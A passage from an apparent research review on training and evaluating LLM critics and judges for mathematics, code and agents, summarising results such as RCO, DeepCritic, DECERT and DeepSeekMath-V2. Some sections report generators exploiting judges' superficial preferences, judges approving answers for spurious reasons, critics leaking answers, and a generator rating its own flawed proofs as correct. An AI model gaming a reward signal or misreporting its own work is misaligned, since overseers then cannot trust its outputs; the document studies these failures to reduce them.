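The table shows results for critics that all started from Llama-3-8B. The first four columns give the accuracy of revised answers, averaged over five Llama generators, and the last gives the critic's accuracy at judging pairs.

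| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP | MBPP+ | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 42.1 | 35.8 | 32.9 | – |
| Untrained | 25.4 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 37.7 | 69.7 |
| Trained on preferred critiques | 21.9 | 60.8 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 65.6 |
| RCO | 32.3 | 71.0 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 77.6 |

Training on preferred critiques had mixed effects and made the critic a worse judge. RCO raised the scores in every column, including RewardBench, although it never trained the critic to compare two answers. The gains on code are much smaller than in mathematics. Part of the improvement over the original answers does not depend on critiques, since the generators reached 22.9% on MATH and 54.4% on GSM8K when Yu and colleagues only asked them to revise.

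A human evaluation of 200 answers shows why preferred critiques are a poor training target. People only slightly preferred RCO's critiques to those of the critic trained on preferences, by 38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties. They preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by a wider margin, 47.5% to 27%. Compared with an untrained Llama-3-70B, RCO had a much larger lead on critiques, 66% to 15.5%, but about the same lead on revisions, 43% to 23.5%.

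Yu and colleagues found that the critic trained on preferences wrote richer and more thorough analyses but often gave vague suggestions. A person comparing two critiques may well reward thoroughness, while a generator needs suggestions specific enough to act on. Even direct preferences about critiques were a poor guide to their usefulness, much as Tang and colleagues found with CriticBench that a correct verdict was a poor guide to a critique's quality.

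Like Tang and colleagues' scoring, RCO can credit a critique for an improvement the generator made on its own. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tackles this problem for tasks without checkable answers. Its method rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the generator follows the critique, and that aspect of the answer improves.

### Finding the first wrong step

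*DeepCritic* shows that, at least in mathematics, a critic can give a generator useful advice even when it is trained only on verdicts and not rewarded for the generator's revisions.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepCritic* that untrained critics tend to repeat a solution's reasoning and then approve it. They had Qwen2.5-72B criticise solutions one step at a time. For each step, it wrote a first critique, then a second that either checked the step by another method or looked for faults in the first critique, and then merged the two. They kept only the solutions for which every final judgment agreed with human labels, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the remaining critiques, about 4,500 in all. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for correctly naming the first wrong step or correctly stating that there was none.

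This training involved no generator, yet the critiques helped when Yang and colleagues showed them to generators. On MATH-500, the trained critic raised the 7B generator's accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% and the 72B generator's from 77.0% to 82.0%. The untrained critic lowered both, to 72.2% and 76.2%. The 72B generator corrected 30% of its wrong answers with the trained critic and 7% with the untrained one, and with either critic it changed about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, the trained critic also raised both generators' scores, but only by two or three problems each.

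The likely explanation is that this verdict contains advice. Unlike "incorrect", "Step 4 is the first mistake" points a generator to the error. Judging and advising therefore differ less when the judge has to locate the error. CTRL and the first stage of Critique-RL instead used a single label for the whole answer.

Even so, a reward for locating the error doesn't check the explanation. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the problem asks for the least sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. The solution calls the smallest number x, sets 4x + 12 = y², and states that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The untrained critic accepts this step. The trained critic substitutes y = 2k, gets x = k² − 3, and concludes that the step is false because y only has to be even. But x is even, so k must be odd, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 divisible by 4.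 The solution doesn't properly justify the step, which may be why the researchers count it as an error, but the critic rejected it for a mistaken reason.

Yang and colleagues also tested a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, whose critiques brought the two generators to 80.0% and 83.4%. They treated this result separately because the model often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error and instead solved the problem, giving away the answer. Any critic whose reward depends on the revision could do the same, since giving the answer is the surest way to get a correct revision. CTRL's prompt forbids this, but its reward doesn't penalize it.

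### Steering software agents

The experiments described so far concern finished answers of a page or less. A software agent works on a repository for many steps, searching files, editing code and running commands, and it can waste most of those steps on a bad idea. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4B and 8B parameters to interrupt such agents every five or ten steps.

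The critic goes through a list of 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misreading the problem, and then gives one or two sentences of guidance. It is not allowed to suggest commands or code. The agent has a limit of 150 steps, and after step 100 the critic is also instructed to recommend submitting finished work.

These are the percentages of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from Python projects. The agents themselves received no training.

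| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash 30B | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The best trained critic raised every agent's score, by 5.6 to 16.0 points, and all six gains are statistically significant. The comparison with the untrained critic matters more, because it shows that interruptions alone don't explain the gains. GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the untrained critic's advice than with no advice, and much better with the trained critic's advice.

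A good part of GLM-4.7-Flash's improvement came from submitting solutions more often. It submitted one on only 36% of issues when it worked alone and on 70% with the untrained critic. This can't explain the result for GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted a solution 95% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the faults that training removed from their 8B critic. Before training, fewer than half of its responses followed the required format, and 19% contained made-up commands. When it did report an error, it was nearly always that the agent hadn't verified its work. In one case where the trained critic helped, the agent kept running a command that duplicated a method. The critic pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file another way, and the agent then solved the task.

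This is weaker support for rewarding revisions than it looks, because Gandhi and colleagues didn't reward the critic for resolved issues. They fine-tuned it on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. For the 4B critic, they then had an LLM judge pick the best and worst of ten critiques by correctness and clarity, and trained the critic to prefer the best. Yu and colleagues had found training on preferred critiques ineffective, but here it improved on fine-tuning alone for all six agents, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The judge's criteria may explain the different results. After fine-tuning, 53% of the critic's guidance was in the right direction but too vague, a fault that the clarity criterion addressed.

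The ban on code made the strongest critic, Opus 4.6, less helpful. When it advised Qwen3-32B, the agent resolved 26.8% of issues with general guidance and 40.6% with specific advice. But much of the extra success came from copying. In a sample of 50 issues, the agent took more than 30% of its final code from the critic's text in 23 cases with specific advice and in one case with general guidance. Small critics can't rely on this because they write worse code than the agents they advise. With the 8B critic, the agent resolved only three to six more issues out of 500 when the critic was trained on general guidance than when it was trained on detailed advice.

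The training tasks came from the same Python projects as the benchmark, but not from the same issues. On 300 issues in other programming languages, the 8B critic raised two agents' scores by only 2 points each. All six agents also started out weak, and a stronger agent that seldom loops or forgets to submit might gain less from a small critic.

### Practice at criticism for the generator itself

Training in criticism can also help a generator that receives no critiques. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models to write programs, but turned 20% of the training problems into judging tasks. In these, the model reads a problem and a program, reasons about them and states whether the program is correct. It earns a reward only for the right verdict.

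On LiveCodeBench, the 4B model's first answers were right 54.2% of the time before training, 56.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 59.0% after training with the mixture. The corresponding figures for the 8B model were 57.5%, 59.6% and 60.8%. Ruan and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep by its score on this benchmark, so the absolute figures are probably slightly too high. The mixture also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on average across all the programming tests, by 1.5 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model, and it did better on logic puzzles unrelated to code.

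Converting more of the problems into judging tasks lowered the 4B model's average score. It fell from 47.2% to 46.2% with half of them converted. With all of them converted, the model got no practice at writing programs, and its average fell to 44.5%, slightly below the 44.8% it had scored before any training.

Ruan and colleagues then used the 4B model as its own judge. It wrote ten programs for each problem and 64 critiques of each program, and they chose the program it most often judged correct. This didn't improve its score. They think that what the model learned about judging helps while it is working out a solution, but helps little when it sees only the finished program.

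## Whether correct verdicts rest on correct reasons

Ruan and colleagues rewarded their model's judgments only for correct verdicts, as in J1's training, so false reasons did not lower the reward. Under such a reward, a judgment with the right verdict would earn full reward even if it falsely complained that the second-largest function fails on negative numbers, although that complaint could mislead a generator.

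A judge that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons may also get other verdicts wrong. For example, a judge that rates tidy answers higher will often be right, because good answers tend to be tidy, but it will fail on tidy wrong answers, such as the neatly explained counting solution in JETTS.

### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how closely LLM judges' reasons match those of human experts. They started from HelpSteer3, a set of paired answers for which experts had recorded which one they preferred and why. The pairs cover code, science and mathematics, general conversation and several languages. Using GPT-5, they split each explanation into separate points and dropped the vague ones, then kept the cases with three to seven points.

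The judge has to list its own reasons, most important first, before it gives its verdict. Another model then compares the two lists. It scores a match as 1 if the judge made the same point with the same evidence, and as 0 if the point is missing, contradicted or too general. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human point, so a broad remark that touches on three bugs can't earn credit for all of them. If S is the highest total score that such a matching allows, rationale consistency is

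RC = (1/N) · Σ (over N cases) S / number of human points

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance. The experts preferred answer B and made four points. Answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. o3 scored 3/4 because it made every point except the one about hashtags. o3-mini scored 0/4 because it made none of them, and instead praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its statement that its advertisements were under 100 characters.

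Across the whole benchmark, o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4 on this measure.

The measure is the share of the experts' points that the judge also made. A judge loses credit for leaving out a point but not for inventing one, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of the best model's reasons were false. The judges also had to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, so they couldn't get a perfect score when the experts made six or seven points. The differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves. These differences barely changed when a different model compared the judges' reasons with the experts', and the ranking was similar on a separate set of creative-writing tasks with other annotators.

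### When only the verdict earns a reward

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models as pairwise judges in two ways. One version, like J1, received a reward only for a correct verdict. The other received this reward multiplied by a score for its reasons, so a high reward required both a correct verdict and good reasons.

The score for the reasons is their average precision, which depends on their order as well as how many match the human experts' points. At each matching reason, the method calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds these shares and divides the total by the number of human points. Suppose the experts made four points and the judge lists five reasons. If the first, third and fourth reasons match, the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4 = 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36.

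| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Reward for the verdict | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward for the verdict × reasons | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons worse than before training. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judge had picked a winner before finding reasons for it. Wang and colleagues argue that careful checking takes effort and only loosely affects this reward, so the judge drifts towards easier cues that bring almost as much reward. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both together nearly eliminated one-sided praise.

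The combined reward also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, the 14B judge's accuracy was 79.1%, against 70.0% with the verdict reward, and the 30B judge's was 82.0%, against 75.7%. On code, the 30B judge's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 code pairs, in which case the gain is eight pairs. In mathematics, the 14B judge gained 12.5 points and the 30B judge did not improve.

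The two versions differ only in their reward, so comparing them gives much better evidence than comparing unrelated judges. It is still unclear why the verdicts improved. The combined reward gives the judge several expert observations about each pair in addition to one label, and that extra information might help even if the judge didn't change how it checks answers.

### Good reasons that no expert gave

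Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons doesn't reliably show whether they are valid. Two reviewers can reject a program for different bugs and both be right, and a reason that sounds like an expert's can cite a line that isn't in the program. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Judging the Justification* and propose checking a judge's reasons against the two answers being judged, without using a human explanation.

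The DECERT method treats the judge's reasoning as a certificate for the verdict and scores it in three ways. Soundness measures whether the answers contain the evidence that each claim cites and whether each conclusion follows from earlier claims. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on. Coverage measures whether the reasons address the important differences between the answers, which a separate model lists without seeing the judge's text. Decision support measures whether the claims that pass these checks are enough to settle the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

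A verdict has decision support if it would hold even if every criterion the reasons leave open favoured the other answer. For code, DECERT gives correctness a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a judge prefers program A to program B but establishes only that A is correct and B isn't. The other three criteria might all favour B, so the worst case is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, and the verdict lacks support. If the judge also shows that A follows the instructions better, the worst case is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the verdict has support.

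This weighting seems sensible for chat answers but odd for code. If only one of two programs works, most people would choose it for that reason alone, but under these weights the judge must also rate it higher in some other respect to prefer it.

To train a judge with DECERT, Sun and colleagues sample eight judgments of each pair of answers and teach the judge to prefer the best judgment to the worst. A judgment with a correct verdict always ranks above one with an incorrect verdict. If all eight verdicts are correct, the judge would learn nothing from a reward based only on verdicts, but DECERT can still rank the judgments by their reasons.

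After this training, Qwen3-8B judged 52.0% of JudgeBench pairs correctly in both orders, compared with 48.3% after training on the same data by verdict alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 42.6% and 39.1%. Both judges improved on code, but in mathematics Qwen's score stayed the same and Llama's fell slightly.

The evidence on the reasons themselves is stronger. Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed with it. A judge that recites stock phrases would fail this test. With DECERT, the share of Llama's reasons that took account of the edit rose from 64.5% to 88.9%. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1%, and the share that no longer supported their own conclusion fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

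Although DECERT uses no human explanations, it also increased agreement with them, from 0.21 to 0.26 on a measure like the Qwen team's. The objection to that measure is right in principle, but in this experiment valid reasons and human reasons mostly coincided. A weakness of DECERT itself is that language models do the checking. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that even a sound argument may not be what led the judge to its verdict.

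### What a generator learns from such a judge

Unsound reasons can also cause trouble when nobody reads them. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3 pairs, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). Unsound reasons lay behind 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's, which the researchers call spurious correctness. They then trained Qwen3-8B with each judge in turn as the generative reward model.

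The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the generator also kept improving on outside benchmarks, but with RRM-32B its scores on them collapsed. They probably collapsed because training amplifies whatever the judge rewards. If a judge scores bulleted lists higher, the generator can increase its reward by writing lists, whether or not its answers improve.

Across the judges in the study, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the trained generator's performance. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons were also sound raised the correlation to 0.95. However, the higher figure comes from only a handful of judges, and the one collapse could account for much of it.

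Lai and colleagues also trained judges with a reward that requires both a right verdict and sound reasons. On HelpSteer3, rewarding only the verdict raised the 14B judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. With the stricter reward, accuracy was 76.3% and the spurious rate was 29.2%. This agrees with the Qwen team's result, although the 8B judge's spurious rate barely changed under the verdict-only reward.

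Generators trained with the stricter judges scored about two points higher on average across eight benchmarks, mostly because of gains in chat. In mathematics and code, the main benefit was that scores fell less. Qwen3-8B started at 67.6% on the 2025 AIME competition and fell to 58.3% after training with the 8B verdict-only judge, but only to 64.2% with its stricter counterpart. The training prompts were general chat requests, so improvement in mathematics was unlikely.

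The measure may favour judges that reason like Gemini-3-Pro, even though Lai and colleagues checked that model's marking against human annotators. Gemini-3-Pro wrote most of the reference reasons and marked the judges' reasons against them. When it acted as a judge, it had the lowest spurious rate of all the models, at most 5.6%.

Thinking at length usually led to sounder reasons on this measure. GPT-5's spurious rate on HelpSteer3 was 20.5% without thinking and 11.7% with it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, as its rate rose from 24.9% without thinking to 29.5% with it.

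### Errors that aren't in the proof

If a critique names an input that breaks a program, someone can check the claim by running the program on that input. A reported gap in a prose proof is harder to check, so an invented one can easily go undetected.

Earlier critics also invented errors. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of ChatGPT's code for human reviewers. Reviewers who had its help outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. But Neowin's *OpenAI bakes "CriticGPT" model to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers* pointed out that it could also report bugs that didn't exist. In an automatic loop, a generator may act on a false report that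 a human reviewer could discard.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train invented errors away. Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it. A complete proof gets 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs in the same way. At first, the verifier's reward was

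reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|)

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because one step lacked justification. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but complains about a different and perfectly good step, earns the full reward of 1.

The remedy is meta-verification, in which a second model checks whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses on both points, and Shao and colleagues trained the meta-verifier to predict the experts' ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. In the example, the reward drops to 0 if the meta-verifier recognizes the complaint as false. Checking a reported problem is easier than finding errors from scratch, because the analysis already identifies where to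 look.

With the new reward, the average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores given to proofs remained as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the verifier for analyses that the meta-verifier rated highly, so some of the rise may reflect skill at earning high ratings. If the rise is mostly real, the critiques clearly improved without the verdicts improving, whereas both improved in the Qwen team's experiment.

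Shao and colleagues then used the verifier as the reward for a proof generator. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it on both tasks, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment lists its faults accurately, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect.

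As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each proof and using meta-verification to check the problems it reported. If meta-verification confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

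The finished model uses its analyses to revise proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring those that report a problem, and writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs.

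These results show that a system built around written criticism can work very well in mathematics. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same search with a verifier trained only on scores, so the results don't show how much of the success comes from meta-verification.

### Rejecting a proof for the right reason

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how often newer models reject a bad proof without finding what is wrong with it. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, separating fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. The models judged each proof and explained their verdict. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

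The figures are percentages. The last column gives credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if the explanation also agrees with the experts.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
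| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 |

Checking the reasons lowered the rejection score by an average of 12.3 points across 11 models, removing about a fifth of the credit for correct rejections. GPT-5.5 lost a quarter of its credit. Claude Opus 4.8 lost less than a tenth, but it had accepted most of the invalid proofs.

GPT-5.5 also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases, it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The omission may well exist, so the error isn't quite invented, but a generator that reads the critique will still try to repair a valid proof.

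Kong and colleagues also trained a 35B verifier with and without a reward for its reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the verifier rejected 67.3% of the invalid ones when trained on verdicts alone and 72.1% when trained on both verdicts and reasons. The version trained on both also accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. The result is in the same direction as the Qwen team's, but the difference is fewer than five proofs. Better training examples and a rule that all eight checks must approve a proof contributed more to the final verifier's performance than the reward for reasons did. The final verifier beat GPT-5.5 on this set.

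Training on verdicts can make a verifier look much better than it is. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30B Qwen3 model to label proofs as correct or incorrect. Its F1 score on 204 competition proofs rose from 37 to 69. This score combines how often the model's approvals are right with the share of correct proofs it approves.

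Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the verifier on 19 hard problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Before training, 60.4% of the solutions it approved had the right answer. After training, 62.6% did, a difference within the noise, while the share of solutions with right answers that it approved fell from 67% to 17%. Some of those solutions may have reached the right number by bad reasoning, but training had mostly made the verifier approve fewer solutions. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognize the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics.

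They also showed that superficial features can help predict whether a proof is correct. On a popular set of human-graded proofs, they tried a rule that marks a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle". It marks any other proof correct if the text contains a line of three dashes, and incorrect if it doesn't. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

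Even a judge with high accuracy can be misleading when correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two very hard olympiad problems, and all the proofs had critical errors. GPT-5 was right about 41 of them, but all seven proofs it approved were wrong. Taking a majority of five verdicts didn't solve the problem.

### When the judge reads the candidate's own reasoning

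A judge can also base its verdict on reasons it has adopted from the generator. Seeing a reasoning model's long working might help a judge find errors, since it contains the steps where they could occur. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested judges with and without this working in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*.

Their main mathematics results are hard to interpret because most of the answers were right, so a judge that approves everything looks accurate. A smaller set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems avoids this. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. The published percentages convert to these counts, first without the working and then with it:

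| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, of 70 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 59 | 8 → 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 4 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 49 | 14 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 5 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 2 → 15 |

When shown the working, both Qwen judges approved almost everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 11 more wrong answers, but also 13 more right ones. Only Llama improved on both right and wrong answers. The pattern was clearer on factual questions, where all seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers by Qwen3-8B when they saw its working. The three strong judges accepted fewer on one of the two question sets. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and working, even the strong judges accepted far more wrong answers after seeing the working. GPT-4o accepted about one in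 six of these wrong answers without the working and most of them with it.

Part of this effect comes from how smoothly the working reads. In another test on factual questions, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the year, at the start of the working. Qwen3-8B's approval rate fell from 91% to 61%, although the answers were the same. When the same statements came at the end, it fell only to 86%.

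The judges in these experiments had to give their verdicts immediately, with no reasoning of their own. A judge that works through the steps before deciding might be harder to persuade, but Tu and colleagues didn't test this.

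## Whether a judge must solve the problem or run the code itself

A judge that works things out before its verdict, unlike the judges in Tu and colleagues' experiments, needs some ability of its own, and researchers disagree about how much. Some argue that checking is easier than solving, so a judge can criticise work it couldn't have produced. For instance, a judge can confirm a factorization by multiplying two large primes, even if it couldn't have found them. Others argue that such shortcuts are rare in mathematics and code, and that a judge without an answer key mostly solves the problem again and compares results, so it fails on problems it can't solve.

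To reject `sorted(nums)[-2]` as a way to find the second-largest distinct value, a judge needs only one input on which it fails. Given [5, 5, 3], even a judge that couldn't write the function can easily work out that the code returns 5 and should return 3. But the judge also has to think of trying a list with a repeated maximum, and a judge that thinks of this could probably have written the function correctly. Approving a repaired version is harder still, because no number of successful inputs rules out a failing one. The judge needs an argument that covers every list, which is close to solving the problem.

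Running the code can show that a function returns 5, but showing that 5 is wrong also requires the expected answer. Working out that answer can be harder than running the code. In CodeJudgeBench, Qwen3 8B picked the test with the correct expected output 54% of the time, barely more often than chance.

### Solving and judging the same problems

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model that can't solve a problem reliably will also struggle to tell its right solutions from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and for each paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can learn little from their style. The 350 pairs include 56 in mathematics and 42 in code.

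A judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its verdicts conflict. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that told it to answer the question itself first. Tan and colleagues describe this as little better than random guessing, which is slightly harsh, because a judge that tossed a coin for each order would be right both times in only 25% of cases. Chance is 50% only for a judge that guesses once per pair and gives the same verdict in both orders. The pairs are hard to tell apart superficially. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that compares numerical representations of the texts, without any reasoning, scored 47.5%.

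Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the problems behind the pairs. These are the percentages each model solved and judged correctly:

| Model | Mathematics, solved | Mathematics, judged | Code, solved | Code, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

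In mathematics, all four models judged better than they solved, but no better than they would have by solving the problems they could and guessing on the rest. The gap is not clear support for the first view, because guessing helps a judge much more than a solver. Suppose GPT-4o judged correctly whenever it could solve the problem and guessed on the other 41%. It would score 69% if it guessed afresh in each order and 79% if it kept the same guess in both. Its actual score was 75%. The same calculation gives a range that includes Gemini's score and lies slightly above Claude's and Llama's.

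On code, all four models were worse at judging solutions than at solving the problems, even though they could judge some solutions correctly by guessing. This is probably because a judge can compare its own numerical answer with the one in a solution, but can't compare programs so easily. Even if it has written a correct program, it can't use that alone to determine whether a different-looking program is also correct.

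A second set of pairs, built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, provides better evidence that solving and judging ability are related. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own pairs, while the other four judges lost only 1 to 7 points. The weaknesses that affect a model's solving seem to affect its judging too.

Models with long reasoning soon did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest effort, including 87.5% in mathematics and all 42 pairs in code, so a model can judge code without running it. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) reported scores from 82% to 91% on a set of 56 mathematics pairs that appears to be JudgeBench's. The highest and lowest scores differ by only five pairs, so this set no longer separates good judges well. A high score also may not carry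 over to other tests. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ranked 21 judges, including the leading models of April 2026, and some moved by up to 14 places between JudgeBench and two other benchmarks.

### Which errors judges miss

JudgeBench varies the judge but takes nearly all its answers from one model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the problem, the generator and the judge. (Some of them also worked on JETTS, whose first author is a different Zhou.) The study used 15 models, including GPT-4o, as both generators and judges. It covered 2,347 mathematics problems, plus questions on general knowledge and logic, but no code. Each judge read one solution at a time, reasoned about it and labelled it correct or incorrect.

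As the problems got harder, the judges rejected more right answers, while the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. In their reasoning, the judges often wrote their own solution for comparison, and if it was wrong, they rejected a right answer for differing from it, which may explain the extra rejections. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. This is direct evidence that judges re-solve problems, but it leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained.

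The generator's strength mattered more for catching errors. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently, so its solution looks sound unless the judge finds the missing case. The first view, that a judge need not solve the problem, therefore holds best for weak generators, whose errors take the least skill to catch.

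Better problem-solvers were generally better judges. Judging accuracy rose almost linearly with mathematical ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard ones. This plateau may not hold for current reasoning models, since most of the 15 judges were older models that answer without long reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o filter out the answers it judged incorrect. On fairly easy problems, this reduced the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest generators, filtering by GPT-4o helped little more than filtering by a 7B judge.

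Current judges show a similar weakness on code. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini judge patches by 35 software agents for 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The judges saw the issue and the patch but couldn't run anything. They accepted failed patches more often from agents that resolved more issues. In a follow-up with eight agents built on another framework, the rank correlation between how many issues an agent resolved and how often the judges accepted its failed patches averaged 0.94.

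Part of this pattern could come from tests that wrongly fail good patches, since a strong agent's "failures" would then include more patches that deserve acceptance. But if the pattern is mostly real, it is a problem for teams that use a judge to decide whether a new agent is better than the old one. In 8 of Li's 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts alone indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

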